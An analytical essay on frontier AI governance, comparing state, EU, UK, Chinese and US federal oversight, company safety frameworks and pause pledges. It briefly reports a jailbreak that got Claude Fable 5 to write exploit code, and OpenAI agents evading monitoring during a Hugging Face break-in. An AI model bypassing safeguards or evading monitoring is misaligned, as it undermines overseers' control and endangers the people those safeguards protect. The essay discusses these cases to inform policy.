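Other safety staff left by choice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls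 and slows down when necessary.

People who resign over principle usually give up money, which makes their warnings more credible than a company's statements about itself. But public resignations overrepresent critics, because colleagues who think the safeguards are adequate have no reason to resign in public. Coxon's departure also shows that a trust, a PBC charter and founders who often talk about risk did not reassure everyone inside Anthropic.

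In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio advised others to leave too. The 2023 crisis at OpenAI suggests that leaving works best when most of the staff threaten to do it together. If only the most worried employees leave, one by one, they give the public information but leave the company with fewer people who would ask for a delay. At Anthropic, there would also be fewer cautious people holding the employee votes that could decide a dispute with the trust.

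### Whether investors' money pays for safety

Developers reply that capital and safeguards go together. Nobody can study the most capable models without the computing power to train and run them, and testing, monitoring and security all cost money. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls capability and safety "mutually reinforcing". Some of its choices fit that description. Ya Libnan quotes Anthropic as saying it has stayed out of image and video generation, which it calls commercially attractive, to save computing power for its research and safety priorities.

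That choice is weaker evidence than it looks, because the saved computing power can also improve the models that Anthropic sells. Investors' money pays for safeguards only if managers spend it on them. The evidence in the prospectus is mixed. Anthropic warns there that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt the share price, which protects the company if investors later complain. But Mowshowitz finds that the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, as a company might when it wants to look normal to buyers. The first evidence after the listing favours Anthropic. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model, and outside investors lacked the votes to prevent it.

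Customers pay for some safeguards directly. A bank, for example, will pay more for a model that keeps its data private and refuses instructions hidden in an email. Kreps doubts that this demand will protect everyone else. She told ABC News that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have grown more careful about dangerous questions, but that competition from open Chinese models with fewer restrictions could lead the companies to reconsider.

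Some investors have a financial reason to want safeguards that protect outsiders. A pension fund that owns 1% of every large company bears 1% of the losses an AI disaster causes those companies. If an early release would add $10 billion to the developer's value but carry a 1% chance of destroying $2 trillion elsewhere in the market, the fund would gain $100 million on the developer and lose an expected $200 million on everything else, so it would prefer a delay. Few funds calculate this for a single model, and the odds would be guesswork. Even a fund that did could not make Anthropic delay, because the company's share structure denies control to cautious investors as well as impatient ones.

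## Divided public oversight of frontier AI

A frontier developer's investors and staff can seldom make it delay a model, so that task falls to governments. Critics often call public oversight of AI "fragmented", which can mean three different things. Authorities may overlap, with several regulating the same conduct. They may leave a gap, with each regulating part of a problem and nobody regulating the rest. Or they may all lack a particular power.

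Overlap between agencies' responsibilities costs developers money but seldom delays safeguards, because a company that must satisfy several rules usually works to the strictest. A gap between those responsibilities produces a lag in coverage. Without the power to block releases, authorities can act only after people have started using a model, which is a lag in order. Merging two agencies would end the overlap between them, but if neither had the power to block releases, the combined agency wouldn't have it either.

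### The rules side by side

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and was the first American state law aimed at frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares both with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed on 6 July 2026. The table compares these laws with the European Union's AI Act, China's 2023 measures on generative AI, and British and US federal practice.

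| Regime | Covers | Before release | Internal deployment | Incident reports | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published framework and transparency report | Framework must address it; summaries go to the state | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation | None |
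| New York | As California, plus over $100 million in computing costs | Much as California | Much as California | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation | None |
| Illinois | As California | As California, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Framework must address it | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $3 million for a repeat violation | None |
| EU | General-purpose models; strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations | Testing, risk assessment and documents, but no approval | Partly, for models that reach the EU market | Serious incidents, without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Commission can demand restriction, withdrawal or recall |
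| UK | Nobody, under any frontier AI law | Nothing; some developers volunteer for tests | No | None specific to frontier AI | None | None |
| China | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Security assessment and filing for services that could sway opinion | No | Illegal content | Fines and suspension, mostly under other laws | Yes |
| US federal | Models with advanced hacking ability, if the developer volunteers | Up to 30 days' government access | No | None | Civil and criminal, for breaching export controls | Export controls, on contested grounds |

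Efficient developers can stay below the computing thresholds. Training compute is commonly estimated as six operations per parameter in use per token (a fragment of text) of training data. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. The European Commission can also apply its strictest duties to a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach, but the American states rely on the compute threshold.

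State penalties are small compared with the money at stake. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the company would be about $2 billion. A state fine could still hurt more than its size suggests if the finding behind it drove away customers or helped others sue.

### How far the state laws overlap

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard. This is more accurate than Levi and colleagues' description of an emerging patchwork, because the laws are largely harmonised and developers sell the same models across the country. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026), so few developers could afford to stop selling there.

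The three states' rules differ mostly in degree. California and Illinois define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. New York sets the threshold for deaths and serious injuries at 100. If a developer learns of a reportable incident on 1 March 2028, it must tell New York and Illinois by 4 March and California by 16 March. The simplest course is to tell all three by 4 March, so California would get its report twelve days before its own law requires.

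Three similar laws do little to fill one another's gaps. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would have depended on how its agents evaded monitoring and what their test was for.

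State laws cover internal deployment better than their critics sometimes suggest. Illinois requires a developer's framework to address risks from the developer's own use of its models, according to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026). But a developer can comply by describing how it manages those risks, and no state official has to agree that the method is good enough.

### Trusting developers and checking on them

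Ziosi and others, in a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, defend this mix of company disclosure and public checks as a way of learning, because developers hold most of the technical knowledge. They note that in the year after California passed the law, models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. Detailed rules written in 2025 could have missed such dangers or locked in the wrong tests.

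John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, also argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. It adds that the laws hold developers to their safety commitments. States can then enforce promises that companies could otherwise quietly drop.

It also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to testing every model for a month and stops after three weeks has broken its framework, while one that commits only to "appropriate" testing and does a week may have complied. The Illinois audit won't remove this incentive, because auditors will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. They don't have to judge whether the developer should have released the model.

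The Carnegie study concedes that California still has to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that takes over AI research completely. The state must also decide how much detail frameworks need and which incident reports to prioritise. Until it does, SB 53 does more to build trust in AI developers than to verify their claims.

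### Europe's power to recall a model

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises compliance, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now demand documents and examine models. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

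This is the closest thing to a settled legal power to stop a frontier model in any Western jurisdiction, but it doesn't require developers to get a licence before release. A developer can release a model once it finishes its paperwork, and officials then have to investigate a product that people already use. Their orders also apply only to the European market, so a developer could withdraw the model there and keep selling it elsewhere.

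The 2026 amendment to the Act, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, mainly concerns other duties. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Legislators therefore chose a lag in coverage, in which a frontier developer already answers to the Commission for its model, but a company that builds a high-risk hiring tool on that model has another year to prepare.

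### Ten gaps in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models and has more technical expertise than most regulators, but it is not itself a regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in November that developers' cooperation with it is voluntary. Cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, learn of an incident or prevail in a disagreement with a company about safety.

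The committee named ten gaps in British law. Ministers lack statutory powers to access models and to restrict or halt their deployment. Developers don't have to report incidents, give evidence of safety before a release, or let independent parties verify their claims. Britain also has too few controls on training and internal deployment, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. The remaining gaps concern the definition of acceptable risk, compensation for people harmed, and protection for whistleblowers.

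Some of these gaps would be quick to fill. Parliament could require incident reports without first defining how much risk the public should accept. It would need that definition for a power to stop releases, or ministers would have to decide each case by instinct. The committee wants several kinds of law at once, including a duty on developers to prevent harm and criminal penalties for people who misuse models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), published a month earlier, said it would also examine the protections in the pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

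Britain's AI policy also has overlaps and gaps outside frontier AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates them, so some victims have nowhere to seek redress. A coordinator could help a worker whom an algorithm had wrongly marked for discipline, but it couldn't halt a frontier release because none of the bodies it coordinated would have that power.

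### China's single gate

China comes closer to requiring permission. Under the Cyberspace Administration's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials can delay the launch, and can suspend the service later.

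The assessment mostly concerns what a chatbot says. The accompanying technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and breaches of individuals' rights. Such a test can keep a politically awkward chatbot off the market while revealing little about whether a model could take over a computer network. China therefore has the power that Britain lacks, but uses much of it against other dangers. The measures also exempt research, internal use and services not offered to the public in mainland China.

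### Voluntary testing in Washington

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models qualified, so the framework would not cover a model that was dangerous only for its knowledge of biology.

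The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the signed text is a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump refused to sign in May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

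### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive security work. Three days later, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg report.

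Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it responded to Lutnick's export control by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom he had not ordered it to cut off.

Researchers at Amazon had prompted the order by finding a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the bypass added little to what attackers could already do. The company also reports that the Commerce Department's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both claims come from the company under the order, but Lutnick's letter gave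 no technical reasons to weigh against them.

The legal basis was new as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a power to control emerging technologies and another to keep goods from foreign military intelligence. Applying these to Fable 5 took three unusual steps:

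- The department treated the model itself as controlled technology, although its earlier rule on AI had covered only model weights.
- It treated use over the internet as an export, although its own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 said that remote access to software is not one.
- It applied a rule tied to specific countries, such as China and Russia, to foreigners of every nationality.

A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators think the department lacks that authority now. One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions, including whether other public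 models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had received a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when to restore access.

On 26 June the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. According to a letter of that date, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The conditions included a commitment to look for security problems proactively, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests.

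A federal department can stop a frontier model within days of its release and get the developer to add a new safeguard in under three weeks. But nobody had published the standard that Fable 5 failed to meet. Developers can't prepare for a standard they don't know about, so this power does little to get a particular safeguard added before release.

It does make companies more willing to consult. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners on the day the government eased the controls. OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its best product for two weeks. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

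### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Another federal agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has approached the developers through consumer law. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

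The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. If a company advertises a safeguard that it has switched off, the agency can treat the advertisement as deception without needing an AI statute. It can also investigate internal documents that a state would never see. But the FTC examines past conduct, so its inquiry overlaps with the work of state attorneys general and doesn't supply the missing power to review models before release.

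Anthropic has said the inquiry could force it to change how it designs its models. Such changes would matter more than a fine, but they would come after the conduct that prompted them.

### Bills that would override the states

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. It can set a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Developers usually want a ceiling, because with a floor each of the fifty states could add its own requirements.

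The Obernolte–Trahan discussion draft, a bipartisan House proposal from early June, would create a federal AI framework and temporarily override certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Sponsors circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill, so the proposal has no legal force. Meanwhile, the administration has opposed state laws in court, with the Justice Department joining xAI's suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

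The Senate draft of September goes further in both directions. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of talks among the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

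The Senate draft would give up state law in exchange for a blocking power that no state has, so safeguards could become stronger even if California's disclosure rules disappeared. The House draft would give up state law in exchange for a federal framework, and the effect on safeguards would depend on what that framework requires and when it starts. If Congress suspended state laws on catastrophic risk for three years from January 2027, and a federal agency took two years to write replacements, developers would face neither set of rules in 2027 and 2028. The Illinois audits due to begin in 2028 would be delayed until 2030.

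A court challenge could also weaken a power to block a model if the model stays on the market during the case, because the public would use it while judges decide whether it is safe. Keeping the model off the market would cost the developer months of sales if the order was mistaken. MONITOR, the Senate bill that would require approval before release, avoids part of this problem because an unapproved model has no users yet.

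There is a good case for a single national authority. Few people can test a frontier model well, so three states competing to hire them may end up with three weak offices. A federal agency can also use classified intelligence about attackers. But Congress can create a national regulator without cancelling the states' disclosure rules before the regulator is ready.

### An industry standards body

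Developers have proposed doing some of this work themselves, and by September three of them were discussing an industry standards body. America's stockbrokers fund and help to govern a similar body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for them and punishes firms that break them. But firms that deal with the public generally have to belong, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve the rules. Without such backing, members could leave an AI standards body when a rule became expensive.

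After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a joint standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It is a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The scale scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it. Developers and officials need a scale like this to judge which discoveries justify withdrawing a model.

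The draft also shows why outsiders object to firms supervising themselves. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two measures, because weaker models could do the same things and the technique worked on a narrow set of tasks. A standard that Anthropic helped write would therefore support its view that the government overreacted. That view may be right, but the standard would be more convincing if someone independent had written it. Amazon's position is also awkward, because it found the jailbreak and also invests in, supplies and competes with Anthropic.

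A public regulator doesn't automatically avoid these ties, because the same small group of people moves between companies and government. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. In Britain, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), why Matt Clifford could keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder, after taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. A regulator can at least publish its officials' interests, make them sit out decisions and answer to legislators, whereas an industry body would have to choose to do the same.

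### One release in three jurisdictions

This section follows the release of Fable 5 through California, the EU and Britain to see where an authority might have delayed it. California's SB 53 required Anthropic to publish a transparency report by release day, 9 June, but no official had to read it before the release. The state's attorney general could have sued if Anthropic had misled the public or broken its own framework, but only for a penalty.

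In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the 10²⁵ threshold or will pass it, so officials can know about a large model during training. Anthropic had to have tested Fable 5 and reduced its risks by release day, but the Commission could not enforce these duties for almost another eight weeks. If Anthropic had released the model in September, the Commission could have investigated at once and demanded its withdrawal from Europe. Even then, the Act would not have required Anthropic to delay the release while officials read the file.

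Britain's AISI had the earliest access to Fable 5 and helped test its safeguards in the weeks before launch, when a warning would have been most useful. If it had found a serious flaw, it could have told Anthropic and the government, but Anthropic could still have released the model.

None of the three could have ordered a delay before 9 June. The US government had also taken part in pre-launch testing and could have sent its export letter then, on the same legal theory. It sent the letter after a competitor's researchers brought it a new finding. An earlier letter would have spared customers from losing a model they had begun to rely on.

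### Whether divided oversight causes the lag

Comparing jurisdictions gives little support to the idea that divided authority is the main cause of weak safeguards. If it were, places with one authority should have better ones. Britain has one national parliament and no competing state laws on frontier AI, yet ministers can't stop a release. China has a single approval process, but it tests mostly for things other than frontier AI safety. The EU has one law for 27 countries, but more than five years passed between the Commission's first proposal in April 2021 and the start of enforcement against general-purpose models. By contrast, California's legislature took up SB 53 in 2025, and the law was in force by January 2026.

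American states have also improved on one another's laws. California allows 15 days for reporting incidents. New York shortened this to 72 hours in its own law, and Illinois kept the 72-hour deadline and added audits. A single national rule might not have been strengthened after its first version, or might never have passed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The moratorium could have blocked all three frontier laws, and Congress had passed nothing to replace them.

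State legislation can be slow, however. Illinois will start audits almost 18 months after signing its law, and companies will release new models several times in that period. The audits will improve how companies run their safety programmes more than they affect any particular release.

Divided oversight probably does harm less directly, by discouraging governments from creating the power to block a model's release. If California ordered a developer to hold back a model, it would in practice be deciding for customers in the other 49 states, which would invite lawsuits and political resistance. British ministers could keep a model out of Britain, but most frontier developers are in the United States and China, where Britain can't control training or internal deployment. Each government therefore has a reason to ask for information and leave the decision about blocking to a body with wider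 authority. For American developers, that body is Congress, which could give a federal agency the power to block a release and leave the states' reporting rules in place.

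## What companies promised and what they did at release

Governments can rarely block a frontier model before release, so the main check at that point is the developer's own safety framework. American states and the EU now give some of these frameworks legal weight, but the developer still writes the rules, runs most of the tests and decides whether its model has passed.

### How a safety framework works

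Most frameworks have two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. A developer first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that could enable severe harm. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, checks how well they work and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A framework is binding only if it also names who makes that judgement and what happens if the company breaks its own rules.

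OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons is typical. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The next threshold, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards for these models during development, whether or not it plans to release them.

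How much OpenAI has promised depends largely on what "sufficiently" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, argues that OpenAI commits itself to little because it rarely specifies how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

Tests also need a safety margin, because models improve between one test and the next. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds", which should warn the company before a model reaches a critical level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80, scores rise by 5 points a month and the company tests every three months. An alert at 75 could come too late, because a model could score 74 at one test and 89 at the next. The alert would have to be at 65 or lower, so that a model scoring 64 at one test would reach only 79 by the next.

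### Five frameworks compared

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks. The table uses OpenAI's framework from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from April 2026 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. For Meta and xAI, it combines 2025 wording quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) with the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 assessment.

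| Developer | Thresholds | Test | Required safeguard | Who decides | If the company breaks its rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by a misaligned model; automated research | Chosen case by case; a risk report every three to six months | For weapons, protection at least as strong as today's; broader goals for the rest | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal investigation; yearly outside review of procedure |
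| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; hacking; self-improvement | Capability tests for each category | Before release at High; during development at Critical | Chief executive or a delegate, unless the safety committee steps in | No outside enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction; hacking; manipulation; automated research; evading oversight | Early-warning tests before a new model's first outside release | Enough to make the remaining risk acceptable | An unnamed "governance function" | Internal review at least once a year |
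| Meta | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons | Whether the model enables specific threat scenarios | A halt to development if Meta can't reduce a critical risk | Management; the board has no stated power over deployment | No audit mechanism |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Benchmarks with numerical limits | No release above the limit | Nobody named | No audit or oversight body |

The thresholds cover different dangers. Anthropic's table has no row for hacking, although METR listed cyber operations among the threats that the company's 2025 policy covered. Anthropic has still restricted access to models because of their hacking skills, which goes beyond what it promised.

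Google DeepMind's framework has a gap because it requires safeguards against misuse only when the company makes a model available outside Google. The company considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. Its rules on models that might evade human control also cover high-risk internal use, which makes sense because such a model is dangerous wherever it runs.

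*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, credits the update with tighter security and a new set of lower thresholds that catch risks earlier. It also calls the governance section thin. In that section's single paragraph, the company says it has clearly defined responsibilities but does not name anyone who holds them.

The weakest part of every framework is the remedy for a breach. Anthropic goes furthest, by letting staff report violations anonymously and having an outside firm check compliance about once a year. That review covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes", so the firm can find that Anthropic followed the procedure for writing its risk report without judging whether the report's conclusions were right.

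State law could supply the missing penalty, but Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate document for their legal duties. Anthropic published its version shortly before California's law took effect. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who works with The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies, criticises it as much thinner than the voluntary document, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. OpenAI (2026) describes its equivalent, published in May 2026, as applying relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework, which still includes practices beyond what the law requires. Either company could therefore break a detailed voluntary promise without breaking its legal one.

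### How Anthropic's pause pledge changed

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The pledge didn't depend on what rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable.

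The third version, released in February 2026, split this pledge in two. One part lists what Anthropic expects to do whatever its competitors do. The other recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic also promises to delay models under certain conditions, which depend on its rivals:

| Rivals' position | Anthropic's commitment |
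|---|---|
| No rival will soon have a comparable model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All close rivals can make such an argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
| At least one close rival can't make such an argument | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

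The last row best fits the current market. Leads are short, and several developers publish too little for anyone to establish that they have contained the risk. Anthropic commits to matching relevant competitors only if it has "strong evidence" about all of them, so one secretive company is enough to release it from the promise.

These commitments also apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning those that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it by replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. If a normal year's improvements are equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9, doubling the pace means multiplying it by 81 in a year (9 × 9).

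Anthropic revised that test in July. Under the revision, the company would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other obstacles kept overall progress steady. It reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. But a model could then be doing most of a laboratory's research without triggering the strictest commitments.

Some other changes strengthened the policy. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of them and approve the reviewers. However, if the company finds that a model already in internal use poses much greater risks than earlier ones, the policy gives it up to 30 days to publish its analysis. The public may therefore learn of the risks after internal use has begun, although this doesn't necessarily mean that safeguards are also late.

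### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI changed its rules in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) recall in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had previously promised not to release any model it rated above "medium risk". The new framework allows OpenAI to release a model rated High if it has sufficient safeguards. The old rating already took safeguards into account, so the change is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, which narrowed the framework's coverage.

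The most disputed change was a clause about rivals. According to The Decoder, it lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. OpenAI can therefore lower its safeguards when it judges that doing so would make little difference, but it can't abandon them simply because a competitor is ahead.

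Google DeepMind uses similar reasoning in every misuse assessment. If another public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker protections, the company can conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk. Meta's 2025 framework based its thresholds on what AI would "uniquely enable", so Meta could make the same argument when other tools already provide the ability.

These clauses rely on marginal risk, the extra risk that one model adds to a world that already contains others. This reasoning is sound for a single decision but misleading when every developer uses it. Suppose attackers succeed 1% of the time when two developers both protect their models, 10% when only one does and 11% when neither does. If both drop their safeguards, each can truthfully say that its own decision added only 1 percentage point, given that the other had dropped them too, but together they raised the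 success rate by 10 points.

Anthropic's policy requires both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. If Anthropic also judges the industry's total risk to be high, it must publish how its protections compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. Google DeepMind's framework has no such requirements.

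### Why companies no longer promise to stop alone

Anthropic's main argument is that the total danger depends on every developer. If one pauses while the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused loses its ability to study the most capable models. Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, making the same point to *Time* about competitors "blazing ahead".

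The argument is strong against a year-long pause but weak against a three-week one, because a developer that is level with its rivals would lose sales by waiting three weeks for a filter, but probably not its ability to do research. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge in anticipation of it. Every developer can use the same argument, which encourages a race to the bottom, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers warn.

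Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gives a less familiar reason. Under the old rules, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a commercially devastating slowdown. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky says this created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to it.

Karnofsky identifies a real problem, but dropping the pause is only one solution. Another would be to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has taken a step in that direction with outside reviews of its risk reports. It must arrange a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. But the reviewers' conclusions don't bind the company.

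Gallagher cites critics who predicted the retreat. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs wouldn't accept the cost. The timing fits both their prediction and the companies' explanation, since a rule that applies to only one competitor becomes harder to keep as competition intensifies. In either case, competition weakened the policies, which supports the view that the race causes much of the lag.

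### The Future of Life Institute's safety index

The institute's summer 2026 index compares companies on what they do as well as what they promise. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. They used evidence available up to 3 June, including a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3.

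The last column below shows the same calculation without the information-sharing domain. It uses published letter grades instead of the reviewers' exact averages, so its values are slightly low.

| Company | Official score | Average without information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.40 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.98 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.80 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.48 |
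| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.00 |

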